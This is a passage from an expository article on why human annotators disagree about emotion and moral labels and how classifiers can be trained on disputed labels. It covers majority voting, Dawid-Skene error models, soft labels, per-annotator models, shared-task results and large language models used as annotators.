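| Different boundaries | People rank items alike but start saying yes at different points | Collect ratings and record who gave them |
| Different values | People agree on what happened and repeat their verdicts later, but the verdicts differ | Decide whose judgement the label records |

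When most annotators disagree on most items, the cause is probably the instructions or the material, and new annotators would disagree too. Yet Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that managers of annotation projects often blamed low agreement on annotators' errors, rejected large amounts of work and refused to pay for it.

Harvey and colleagues suggest improving the instructions when annotators disagree because of their values or opinions. This suits a company that wants moderators to apply its own policy. But if the aim is to find out what people consider offensive, stricter instructions would replace the annotators' values with the instruction writer's.

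The signs in the table can also overlap. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), workers decided how neighbouring pieces of text were connected, for example whether one gave the cause of the other. The researchers attributed 31% of the disagreements to inherent ambiguity and 11% to error. Some of the ambiguity came from missing context, because workers saw only a sentence or two around each passage and had to imagine the rest of the novel. No one could have distinguished these causes using only the votes.

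Changing one thing at a time is a more informative way to find out why annotators disagree. Suppose six annotators labeled the message "Fine. Do whatever you want." as anger and three labeled it as sadness. The builders could show ten new people the previous message in the conversation as well. If nine of them chose anger, missing context would be a likely explanation. If the split remained, the builders could allow several labels and see whether people chose both anger and sadness. If people still chose only one, the builders could check whether those who chose sadness rarely label any message as anger. A vote or two can shift by chance, so the builders should try this on a hundred messages before drawing conclusions.

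### Three readers of Hemingway

In November 2026, Öhman and colleagues looked for such patterns in three data sets, starting with the passages from *The Old Man and the Sea*. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, which many researchers would consider too low for usable labels. The three annotators were all women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and members of the same research group, so differences in age, sex or first language can't explain the disagreement.

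Some of the disagreement comes from one annotator who left most of the passages blank. When the researchers counted her blanks as "no emotion", her F1 agreement with each of the other two annotators was about 0.08. On the 184 passages she labeled, it was 0.39 with one and 0.38 with the other. However, the other two also agreed more with each other on those passages (0.49, compared with 0.38 overall), so the passages may have been easier. Ohman and Koufakou's evidence for low engagement is that she hadn't picked out the most emotional passages and had left similar gaps in other work. Yet dropping her labels slightly lowered the F1 scores of classifiers trained on the data, so her labels were probably worth keeping.

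The disagreements between the two active annotators followed a clear pattern. When one chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as she usually did. Each also combined the two labels in her own answers more often than her overall use of them would predict. This fits content that expresses both emotions, although the labels may also overlap in meaning.

The results for fear and anticipation were different. When one annotator chose fear, the other chose anticipation 1.5 times as often as usual, but each annotator used the two labels together less often than expected. The two emotions seem to have been alternative readings of the same passages. For example, a man waiting for a shark may seem afraid to one reader and expectant to another. The evidence is weaker than for anger and disgust because the pattern didn't hold in the opposite direction.

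One annotator never combined anger with joy, while the other did so 1.3 times as often as expected. They may disagree about whether anyone can feel both at once, or the second may add labels more readily, since she gave slightly more labels per passage (2.21 compared with 2.06). Two annotators are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

A soft label can't separate the causes of disagreement, because different sets of answers can produce the same shares. If three annotators produce a label with two thirds for fear and one third for anticipation, two may have chosen fear and one anticipation. Or one may have chosen both emotions, another fear alone, and the third "no emotion". The third may also have left the passage blank, if the dataset's builders counted blanks as "no emotion". Öhman and colleagues therefore recommend keeping every annotator's original answers and recording blanks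 separately from "no emotion".

### Presence, intensity and labelling habits

Two annotators may disagree about whether a message contains any fear, or only about how strong the fear is. Öhman and colleagues measured these two kinds of disagreement separately in 5,655 English texts from BRIGHTER, each with between 5 and 30 ratings from 0 to 3. For presence, they measured how evenly people split between 0 and any higher rating, on a scale from 0 (no split) to 1 (an even split). The average ranged from 0.22 for anger to 0.46 for fear. For intensity, they compared only the ratings above 0, on a scale where 1 is the full distance from low to high. The average difference was between 0.17 and 0.22 for all six emotions.

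People can therefore disagree a lot about whether an emotion is present and much less about its strength once they see it. Disagreement about presence matters more to someone building a detector. But the comparison between anger and fear needs care, because texts that everyone rates 0 count as perfect agreement. An emotion that few texts express will have low average disagreement even if people disagree badly about those few. Kappa has the opposite effect and makes rare emotions look unreliable.

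GoEmotions records which rater gave each label, so Öhman and colleagues could separate a rater's general labeling habits from where that rater draws the boundaries of particular emotions. They compared the number of labels each rater gave with the number other raters gave the same comments. Of the 76 raters with enough data, half differed from the other raters by no more than about an eighth of a label per comment on average, while a few others gave far more labels.

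The researchers then examined six pairs of neighbouring emotions, such as anger and annoyance, or sadness and grief. A rater who chooses many labels will often choose both members of a pair, so they adjusted for how many labels each rater tended to choose. Raters still differed, and the same person could combine one pair unusually often while keeping another separate. A single score for how strict someone is would not capture this pattern. Some of these preferences could be due to chance when the pairs are rare, and the evidence would be stronger if each rater showed the same preferences in both halves of the comments she labelled.

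### The case against keeping every disagreement

Annotators sometimes make mistakes, and anyone who keeps every minority label will keep those mistakes too. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how common such mistakes are. Four annotators read 500 pairs of texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one answer and had to give a reason for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each answer and reason, including their own, made sense, without being told who had written it.

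The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own answers and rejected the rest. In one pair of texts, the first said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that inserts can cost as much as $5. An annotator marked this as a contradiction because the text said "5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected that answer, presumably because the first text gives only the lowest price. Two of the annotator's three colleagues accepted the answer, so a check by colleagues would have kept the mistake.

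Weber-Genzel and colleagues raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 by removing answers that annotators rejected when they reviewed their own work. Instead removing answers that most of the other annotators rejected raised it to 0.69, but this is weak evidence of better labels, because removing such answers will almost always increase agreement. The annotators had also read one another's reasons before judging their own answers, so some may have rejected an answer because they were persuaded, not because they noticed a mistake. Even after the self-check, the pairs had 1.5 different answers on average, so much of the disagreement was apparently not error, at least in the annotators' own judgment.

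Reasons may be less revealing for emotions. A reason like "I didn't notice that she was joking" exposes a mistake, but "it sounds angry to me" doesn't help anyone decide whether the label is right. Giving reasons also takes time. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 pairs over both rounds, or nearly five minutes per pair. Builders of large data sets will have to ask for reasons on only a sample of items, preferably one that includes many disputed items.

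### Control items and repeated labels

A control item is one whose answer is not in serious doubt, such as "I passed! I'm so happy!" Builders mix a few into the work without announcing them. Suppose there are seven labels, and annotators must get at least four of five control items right. Someone who clicks at random would pass about once in 540 attempts, while someone who gets each control item right 95% of the time would pass 98% of the time. If builders used disputed items as controls, they would fail careful annotators for disagreeing with the builders' answers. Clear cases detect carelessness well, but they can't show whether annotators handle borderline messages sensibly.

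Having annotators label the same messages twice helps show whether they disagree consistently or waver over borderline messages. If Ana and Ben agree with each other on 80% of messages, and each also matches their own earlier labels on only 80%, random slips alone would produce both figures, so there is no sign that they hold different standards. If they still agree with each other on 80% but each repeats 95% of their own labels, most of their disagreement is stable. An annotator who changes her labels may be honestly wavering over borderline messages rather than being careless. Builders can check whether her changes fall mostly on messages that also divide other people.

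Few researchers ask the same annotators to label the same items twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such repeated labels, out of more than 80,000 in an archive of language research. One of their interviewees said of the idea, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait between the two rounds. Annotators may still remember their answers after a day, but they may have changed their minds after a year.

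In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) present a statistical model of repeated judgements in which the chance of a correct label depends on how difficult the item is, how the annotator generally behaves and what happens at that moment, such as a distraction. A further term represents an annotator's own stable reading of an item. If each person labels an item only once, researchers can't tell that reading from a slip.

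Applying this approach to the VariErr data, Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement reflects stable differences between people more than difficult items. Their evidence is mixed. They had said that, if so, variance between the people who gave the labels, and between particular pairs of people, should be much larger than variance between items. Both were smaller, at 0.02 and 0.23 compared with 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, some of whom accepted other people's answers more readily. This may simply reflect how strict each judge was, and it comes from only four people. Chew and colleagues also caution that annotators can agree consistently because they use the same shortcut, so a stable pattern doesn't prove that several readings are valid.

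Dataset builders also use agreement to decide which raters to keep. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) describes the checks used for MSP-PODCAST, a collection of emotional speech, including dropping raters whose agreement stays low and pausing the work when agreement falls below a threshold. This is safer than discarding every recording without a majority label, which Chou calculates would remove 45% of the collection. But a rater's agreement can be low because she is careless or because she carefully applies unusual standards. A careful rater would pass the control items and give the same labels a month later, so builders should check both before removing a rater.

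## Training on disputed labels

Even after builders have removed careless annotators, many messages will still have split votes, and a classifier needs a definite training target. Suppose that, of all the people who might have annotated "Fine. Do whatever you want.", 60% would choose anger, 30% sadness and 10% neutral. The builders can't see these shares, only the answers of the few people they hired. Every method of turning those answers into a training target assumes something about what the right answer is.

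### Majority vote

Majority voting makes most sense if each message has one correct label and annotators find it more often than they miss it.

With three annotators, the probability that at least two choose anger is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%. At least two choose sadness 22% of the time and neutral 3% of the time. In the remaining 11%, all three give different answers and there is no majority. With 25 annotators, anger gets more than half the votes 85% of the time, but if the sender was actually sad, the larger panel makes the wrong label more likely.

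Majority voting makes a classifier overconfident. Suppose the training data contain thousands of messages that 60% of annotators would label anger, 30% sadness and 10% neutral. Three annotators read each message, and the builders drop those without a majority. Of the remaining messages, 73% are labelled anger, 24% sadness and 3% neutral, and training pushes the classifier's probabilities towards these numbers. If the builders had hired one annotator per message and kept every label, the classifier would have learned 60%, 30% and 10%, at a third of the cost.

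Chou reports that the usual majority rule, which drops clips without a majority label, discards about 31% of IEMOCAP and 36% of CREMA-D, another collection of acted speech. A classifier in use will still have to label clips like these. Chou proposes an "all-inclusive rule" that keeps every clip and every rating. On four English collections, classifiers trained this way scored better on the complete test sets than those trained only on clips with a clear winning label.

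When annotators can choose several emotions, dataset builders often take a separate vote on each one. For instance, *Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (2025) counts an emotion as present if at least two of three annotators, or three of five, marked it. This rule can produce a label that no annotator chose. If one annotator marks only anger, another only sadness and a third only disgust, no emotion gets two votes and the message counts as unemotional.

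### A hidden label and each annotator's errors

A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a way to weight them differently when nobody knows the right answers. They had medical records in mind, where several observers record the same fact about a patient and each makes mistakes.

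Their model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody sees. Each annotator has her own table of error rates, such as how often she answers "sadness" when the true label is anger. An algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, for example the majority votes. It uses the guesses to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until little changes. The probability that the true label is k is proportional to

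π_k × θ_1(k) × θ_2(k) × … × θ_M(k)

where π_k is how common label k is overall, and θ_m(k) is the probability that annotator m would give the answer she gave if k were true.

Suppose Ana labels a message anger, Ben and Carla label it sadness, and the two emotions are equally common. Ana labels both emotions correctly 90% of the time. Ben and Carla each label 80% of sad messages correctly, but they also label 40% of angry messages as sadness. The joint probability of anger and these three labels is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and for sadness it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. The model therefore gives anger a probability of 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.032), or 69%, although two of the three annotators chose sadness.

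This works well if Ben and Carla make their mistakes independently. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the model's key assumption is that once the true label is fixed, one annotator's answer doesn't help predict another's. If the same supervisor taught both to read curt messages as hurt, their two votes provide little more evidence than one, but the model will count them as two.

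A more serious problem arises when annotators draw the boundary of anger in different places. For example, ten annotators might label 100 messages. All ten call 30 of the messages angry, and none of them calls another 50 angry. The remaining 20 are curt notes that seven annotators call angry and the other three do not. The hidden labels that best fit these votes are the ones the seven gave. The model therefore estimates that the other three miss 40% of angry messages (20 out of 50), and it assigns the 20 curt notes a probability close to 1 of being angry. But the three may have made no mistakes and may simply use the word more strictly.

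A later model called GLAD adds the difficulty of each item. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), an annotator with ability α labels an item of easiness β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2 and 55% when β is 0.1. This handles borderline messages better, but it treats them as hard items that still have a correct label. It is the statistical counterpart of epistemicism, the view that a sharp line exists but we don't know where it is.

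Basic emotion theorists and moral realists can both accept that there is a true label nobody sees. But Dawid and Skene's algorithm finds the label that best explains the annotators' votes, which may not match what the sender felt or whether the action was wrong. *DAiSEE* (2016) used the algorithm to produce "ground truth" for how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated people looked in short videos. If bored people often look attentive, the annotators will all make the same mistake, and the algorithm can't detect it.

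The method also needs annotators who have labelled some of the same items. *Learning Moral Diversity* reports that some groups of annotators in its collection of moral tweets had no tweets in common. If two such groups label differently, nobody can tell whether one group is stricter or the other received milder tweets.

### Soft labels

With soft labels, the builders stop looking for one answer and train the classifier to predict the shares. If p_c is the share of annotators who chose category c, and q_c is the probability the classifier gives it, the penalty for one message is the cross-entropy

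H(p, q) = −Σ p_c ln q_c

For the running example this is −0.6 ln q_anger − 0.3 ln q_sadness − 0.1 ln q_neutral. As with the yes-or-no answers about who is tall, it is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the shares. To see why this holds for any number of categories, note that ln x is never greater than x − 1, and equals it only when x is 1. Putting q_c/p_c in place of x gives

Σ p_c ln(q_c/p_c) ≤ Σ p_c (q_c/p_c − 1) = Σ q_c − Σ p_c = 0

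because both sets of numbers add up to 1. Rearranging, −Σ p_c ln q_c is at least −Σ p_c ln p_c, and the two are equal only when every q_c equals p_c.

A classifier that outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, matching the soft label, has a penalty of 0.90. One that outputs 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 has a penalty of 1.21, which is worse than the 1.10 for giving all three categories equal probability. With the hard label "anger", the confident classifier would have the lowest penalty of the three.

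The difference between a classifier's penalty and the lowest possible penalty, here 1.21 − 0.90 = 0.31, is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Researchers use it to measure how far predictions are from annotators' shares. Swapping p and q in its formula gives a version that is also zero only when the two distributions match, and is 0.51 when the classifier puts everything on anger. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) warns against the swap because it mistakenly treats that second case as the swapped version's lowest point. The choice between the two versions matters only when a classifier can't match the shares exactly.

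Builders can get this effect without storing shares. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a method that draws a new hard label for each message in every round of training, so "Fine. Do whatever you want." would be labeled anger in about 60% of rounds and sadness in about 30%. On average, these labels move the classifier in exactly the same direction as the soft label, but each update is noisier.

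Training on soft labels means treating the annotators' judgements as what the classifier should predict. Singh and colleagues go further and argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the ground truth. That is right for a moderator who wants to know how readers will take a message, but wrong for someone who wants to know what the sender felt, since the percentage of readers who think the sender was angry doesn't measure how angry the sender was.

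### What the comparisons found

The best-known early test of training on disputed labels used photographs of animals and vehicles. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 tiny images, about 51 per image, for a dataset called CIFAR-10H. They trained eight kinds of network on soft labels, which record the share of people who chose each category, and compared them with the same kinds trained on the original hard labels, which give each image a single category. Averaged over the networks, soft labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on images similar to the training set. On a much less similar set, in which a zebra counted as a horse, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong.

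Part of such a gain could come from relabelling, since fifty new judgements will also correct some bad labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the effect of correcting labels from the effect of making them soft. They had about six people relabel each image in a set of handwritten digits, then compared training on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. On digits that divided the annotators, networks trained on soft labels that gave less weight to "unsure" answers were 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the new majority labels, depending on the network. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that soft labels improve accuracy, but that their larger benefit is to bring the network's probabilities closer to people's on difficult images.

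About 3% of the digits got a new majority label, and Pavlovic and colleagues largely treat these changes as corrected errors. But the original labels came from the writing process, so they presumably record which digit the writer meant. If someone wrote a 4 that most readers take for a 9, the new label matches how most people read the digit but not what the writer meant.

Singh and colleagues compared hard and soft labels on three data sets. In ChaosNLI, people judge whether one sentence follows from another. In POPQUORN, they judge how polite a text is. The third data set is a subset of CIFAR-10H that includes many of its disputed images.

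| | ChaosNLI | POPQUORN | CIFAR-10H, selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators per item | 100 | 6.7 | 50 |
| Accuracy, hard labels | 51.8% | 52.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, soft labels | 55.3% | 52.0% | 78.1% |
| Divergence, hard labels | 0.367 | 0.430 | 0.596 |
| Divergence, soft labels | 0.319 | 0.361 | 0.406 |

Singh and colleagues say that divergence fell by 32% on average, but their own figures give falls of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%. Some fall was expected, because soft-label training directly minimises divergence. The accuracy results are more interesting, since accuracy rose on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. The soft-label classifiers' uncertainty also matched people's somewhat better from item to item, though on ChaosNLI the correlation between them only rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

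In Ohman and Koufakou's experiment with the Hemingway passages, hard labels gave the best F1 score but the worst cross-entropy. The classifier's F1 score was 0.616 with hard labels, 0.589 with soft labels, and 0.607 with soft labels weighted by how intense the annotators found each emotion. Its cross-entropy, where lower is better, was 0.681 with hard labels, 0.577 with soft labels, and 0.548 with the weighted ones.

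Ohman and Koufakou defined "hard" labels unusually, counting an emotion as present if any annotator had marked it, so one vote out of three was enough. A classifier trained on soft labels should give such an emotion a probability of about a third, and it will be scored as missing the emotion unless the cut-off for "present" is very low. The best cut-off for both soft-label classifiers was 0.10, the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap. They also ran each classifier only once, and differences of 0.01 to 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

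*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing 14 training methods on six data sets. Two of the simplest methods, training on soft labels and treating every annotator's answer as a separate training example, often did best. In the running example, these two methods have the same ideal solution, because the penalties for ten copies of the message, six labelled anger, three sadness and one neutral, add up to ten times the soft-label penalty. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) found that such methods can also make classifiers fairer than majority voting does, but only in some configurations.

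### Ratings and rankings

When annotators have rated how angry a message is, developers can train a program to predict the rating (regression). The penalty for errors determines what the program learns. If five annotators rate a message 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (high), the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.6, which indicates a little anger. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between prediction and rating, the best prediction is the median, 0, which indicates no anger.

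Regression treats the step from 0 to 1 as the same size as the step from 2 to 3. This is doubtful for emotions, because on an anger scale the first step is from no anger to some. Regression also treats one person's 2 as equal to another's. Builders can subtract each annotator's average rating to correct for people who rate everything high, but this also wrongly lowers the ratings of someone who happened to receive the angriest messages.

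Dawid and Skene's model, by contrast, ignores the order of the ratings. As *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) explains, it treats the levels of a scale as separate categories, so mistaking "very low" for "low" counts as no smaller an error than mistaking it for "very high". With five levels, it also has to estimate 20 error rates per annotator. In DAiSEE, only 87 of 9,068 clips were finally labelled "very high" for frustration, so there is very little evidence about how each annotator rates clips at that level.

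Rankings avoid the problem of unequal scales. In the usual model, every message has a score s, and the probability that an annotator judges message A angrier than message B is 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))). If A's score is higher by 1, the annotator picks A 73% of the time. The model assumes that all messages lie on one line from least to most angry. Like any ranking, it can't show where anger begins, because adding 5 to every score leaves the differences, and therefore the predictions, unchanged.

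### A membership of 0.6 and 60% of the votes

In ordinary set theory, a thing is either in a set or not. In fuzzy set theory, which the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, it can belong to a degree between 0 and 1. A curt message might have a membership of 0.6 in the category "angry", meaning it is angrier than a borderline case but not a clear example. Fuzzy set theory fits the view that truth comes in degrees.

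A share of 60% describes a group of people, and it predicts that the next annotator will say "angry" with a probability of 0.6, which anyone can check. A membership of 0.6 doesn't predict this because, as with the degrees of truth in Tom's case, annotators who all put the anger at 0.6 might all say yes when forced to choose, which would make the share 100%.

Degrees of membership and shares of annotators also follow different rules. Under the standard fuzzy rules, a message that is angry to degree 0.6 is "not angry" to degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and "angry and not angry" to the smaller of the two, 0.4. This captures how people talk about borderline cases ("well, he is and he isn't"), but no consistent annotator would call a message both angry and not angry. Similarly, a message that is angry to degree 0.6 and sad to degree 0.5 is both to degree 0.5. If 60% of annotators mark anger and 50% mark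 sadness, however, the share who mark both could be anything from 10% to 50%.

Training pushes a classifier's output towards the target number, whether that number is the degree to which an example belongs to a category or the share of annotators who chose the label. An output of 0.6 could therefore mean either, and only someone who knows how the builders collected the labels can tell which. To train on degrees of membership, builders have to ask annotators for degrees and check that they roughly agree, since an average of 0.6 can also come from six answers of 1 and four of 0.

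Researchers often treat the share of annotators who chose a label as the degree to which a text belongs to that category. Kurniawan and colleagues use fuzzy set theory to build measures of how well a classifier's predictions match annotators' judgements, and *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) does something similar for two standard scores. The mathematics works for any numbers between 0 and 1, but a share of votes still doesn't measure how angry a message is. The BRIGHTER ratings give a reason to keep vote shares separate from emotional strength. Öhman and colleagues found that people disagreed far more over whether a text expressed fear than over whether it expressed anger, yet those who did see the emotion differed about equally over its strength.

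### One output for each annotator

Builders can train a classifier to predict each annotator's label instead of merging the labels into one. This doesn't require deciding which annotator is right. A prediction for one annotator is correct if it matches that annotator's label, even if another annotator chose a different one.

*Learning Moral Diversity* does this for moral tweets. Its classifier first gives each tweet scores that are the same for every annotator. The simpler version then adds a few numbers that represent one annotator's leanings. In the running example, scores of 2.0 for anger, 1.3 for sadness and 0.2 for neutral give probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. For an annotator who is reluctant to call anything anger, the classifier might subtract 1 from the anger score. The probabilities become 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, so it predicts that she will choose sadness.

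With 23 annotators and three possible answers, the simpler version adds only 69 numbers for each of the five moral foundations. The second version gives each annotator separate weights for 256 features of the tweet, so it can represent someone who is strict about some kinds of tweet and lenient about others. When predicting individual annotators' labels, an ordinary classifier had an F1 score of 62.6 out of 100, the simpler version 66.8 and the second version 72.8. The gains were largest for authority and purity, which had some of the lowest agreement between annotators.

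Some improvement was almost inevitable, because the ordinary classifier gives one answer per tweet, which can't match both annotators when they disagree. Much of the simpler version's gain also comes from information about how often each person uses each label, since it did about as well when the researchers replaced its learned numbers with plain label frequencies. The second version must have learned something more specific.

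However, the second version was much worse at predicting a tweet's merged label. To get a merged prediction, the researchers averaged the outputs for all 23 annotators, including those who had only labelled tweets on other subjects. The classifier was in effect predicting how a person who had labelled tweets about one controversy would have labelled a tweet about another.

Chou found the opposite for speech. Chou trained seven classifiers on IEMOCAP clips of four emotions: one on hard labels, one on soft labels, and one on each of five raters' labels. Taking the clips' majority labels as correct, Chou measured each classifier's recall, the share of clips of each emotion that it recognised, averaged over the emotions. The hard-label classifier scored 57.5% and the soft-label classifier 57.1%. Combining the five raters' classifiers gave 60.2%, and combining all seven gave 61.5%.

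The individual classifiers were poor on their own. One rater's classifier recognised 77% of happy clips but only 8% of neutral ones, and another's recognised 87% of neutral clips but only 11% of happy ones. Chou's system had a final layer that learned how to combine them, whereas the moral classifier took an average. This probably explains why individual judgements helped to predict the majority in Chou's system but not in the moral classifier. Some of Chou's gain may also come from combining several classifiers of any kind, since merging just the hard-label and soft-label ones already raised recall to 58.6%.

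### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Since 2021, research teams have tested such methods on the same data in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements. The first used six existing data sets, including images, and few teams entered. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, which concentrated on hate speech, misogyny, abuse and offensive language. Thirty teams submitted predictions of the share of annotators who chose each label.

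In the third edition of the Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared task, teams could also predict each annotator's own answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three teams that best predicted the share of annotators choosing each label all predicted individual answers first and then added them up. This is decent evidence that modelling annotators separately helps even when only the overall split matters. But those teams also differed from the rest in other ways, and none of the four data sets was about emotions or moral judgements.

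Individual annotators' answers were hard to predict when there were many annotators. In one data set, 506 annotators judged whether online replies were ironic. A program that always gave the most frequent answer was wrong 31.6% of the time, and the winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time. No other team did significantly better than the simple program. On a data set with only four annotators, who had labelled every item and explained their answers, the best system was wrong 12.4% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the simple program. However, the systems could use those explanations, which can reveal the answer.

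Every annotator in the 2025 test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't measure how well a model predicts the labels a new person would give. Most users of a moderation tool have not labelled any of its training data. For them, builders have to choose which annotators' predicted labels to use and how to weight them, so they still have to decide whose judgement the label should record.

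### How few annotators are enough

When three annotators label a message, the share who choose anger can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true share is 0.6, the standard error is 0.28 with three annotators, 0.15 with ten and 0.07 with fifty. A soft label from three people is therefore a poor estimate of the true share for any one message.

Having only a few labels per message is less of a problem for training than it seems, because the errors go in both directions. Over thousands of similar messages, the average share is still about 0.6, unlike the average majority label. Builders with a fixed budget can therefore reasonably collect a few labels for each of many messages. A large network may, however, memorise individual messages and learn that one of them is 100% angry because three people happened to agree.

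The choice of penalty also matters more when there are few annotators. Suppose each message has a single label, which is anger 60% of the time, sadness 30% and neutral 10%, and the penalty is the total distance between the classifier's probabilities and that label. The average penalty is then 2 × (1 − 0.6 q_anger − 0.3 q_sadness − 0.1 q_neutral), where each q is the probability the classifier gives that label. This is lowest when the classifier puts all the probability on anger. With cross-entropy, it would have learned the 60/30/10 shares from the same labels. One team in the 2025 competition trained its irony detector with a distance penalty because the organisers scored entries by distance, and the team shared first place on that data set. Matching the scoring rule was sensible for the competition, but a distance penalty is a risky way to learn how divided people are when each item has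 only a few labels.

Builders can also get more information from each annotator. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) asked people to estimate the probability of different answers instead of picking one. With only one or two people per image, these probabilities were better training data than ordinary votes. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) suggests giving the classifier the number of answers behind each share, so that two out of three counts for less than 200 out of 300. The advantage over plain soft labels was small and uncertain.

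### Torn readers and opposed groups

More annotators would give a more accurate estimate of the share who consider a message hateful, but a share of 50% can describe two different situations. Every annotator may be unsure and might answer differently tomorrow, or half may be sure that the message is hateful and half sure that it isn't.

One of the data sets in the 2023 competition shows annotators disagreeing by group. Three Muslim immigrants in Britain and three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit as hateful or not. On some tweets the two groups disagreed completely, and in every such case the Muslim annotators saw hate and the other three saw none. Each of these tweets gets a soft label of 0.5, the same as a tweet that six people were unsure about. A moderator who sees only the 0.5 might decide that the tweet is unclear and leave it up, although all three Muslim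 annotators found it hateful.

The difference shows up if builders can estimate how likely each annotator is to say yes. If annotator j says yes with probability p_j, and the average over all annotators is p, then

p(1 − p) = average of p_j(1 − p_j) + variance of the p_j

The first term on the right measures how uncertain the individual annotators are, and the second measures how much they differ from one another. When p is 0.5, the left side is 0.25. This comes entirely from the first term if six annotators are each at 0.5, and entirely from the second if three are at 1 and three are at 0.

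Builders can estimate these probabilities by asking the same people again after some weeks, or by using a classifier with an output for each annotator. The classifier costs less, but it infers a person's answers from how she labelled other messages. If it was trained on only a few of her labels, it will usually predict something close to the average across annotators. Two opposed groups will then look like people who are each undecided.

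## Large language models as classifiers and annotators

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can label a message without training on labelled examples. A user can enter "Fine. Do whatever you want." and ask which emotion it expresses, and will get an answer in words. Researchers and companies increasingly use these models in place of human annotators.

### Learning "anger" from how people use the word

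Training starts with a vast collection of books, news and online discussion. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It is penalized the way classifiers usually are, with a larger penalty the less probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The writer of the text therefore supplies the label without meaning to. After "He read the email twice and slammed the laptop shut. He was", writers use "furious" more often than "grateful". Over billions of such passages, the model learns which situations people call infuriating or unfair.

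Unlike an ordinary classifier, a large language model can answer with a label that isn't on a fixed list, such as "resignation", and can use context, such as the fact that a message was a reply to a question about painting a shed.

Writing is an unrepresentative sample of life. Novelists tend to mention a scowl when it matters to the plot, so a scowl probably signals anger more reliably in a story than in real life. A model trained on stories could learn what people believe about angry faces without learning how angry people look.

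In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result was a vector, a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion word. They could then measure how strongly other texts activated it.

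In one test, a user writes that he feels great because a painkiller has stopped his pain. Raising the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, with everything else unchanged, made the "terrified" vector more active. The vector responded to the danger rather than the writer's mood. An annotator labelling the writer's emotion should still choose something like relief, so a strongly active vector doesn't necessarily give the right label.

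The 171 vectors differed most along a dimension from unpleasant to pleasant, which correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence. The second-largest dimension correlated at 0.66 with arousal. Together the two accounted for 41% of the variation, leaving most of it outside valence and arousal, as semantic space theorists and constructionists would both expect. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the valence and arousal dimensions surprising and think that much simpler word statistics might show them too. The vectors aren't evidence that the model feels anything, and because it wrote the stories itself, they may contain its stereotypes of each emotion.

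### Where ground truth comes back

After this first stage, developers usually tune a model on people's ratings of its answers, so the raters' views about what is rude, kind or fair influence its labels. Testing the model still requires ground truth, because scoring its answers means comparing them with reference answers. Researchers also often reintroduce the fixed list of categories by putting it in the instructions.

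*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 2,000 comments from the GoEmotions data set, using its 28 labels. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and stronger models might do better. Each model labelled every comment 40 times, with varying amounts of randomness in its answers. The researchers compared each label's share of the model's answers with its share of the annotators' answers, on a scale from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap).

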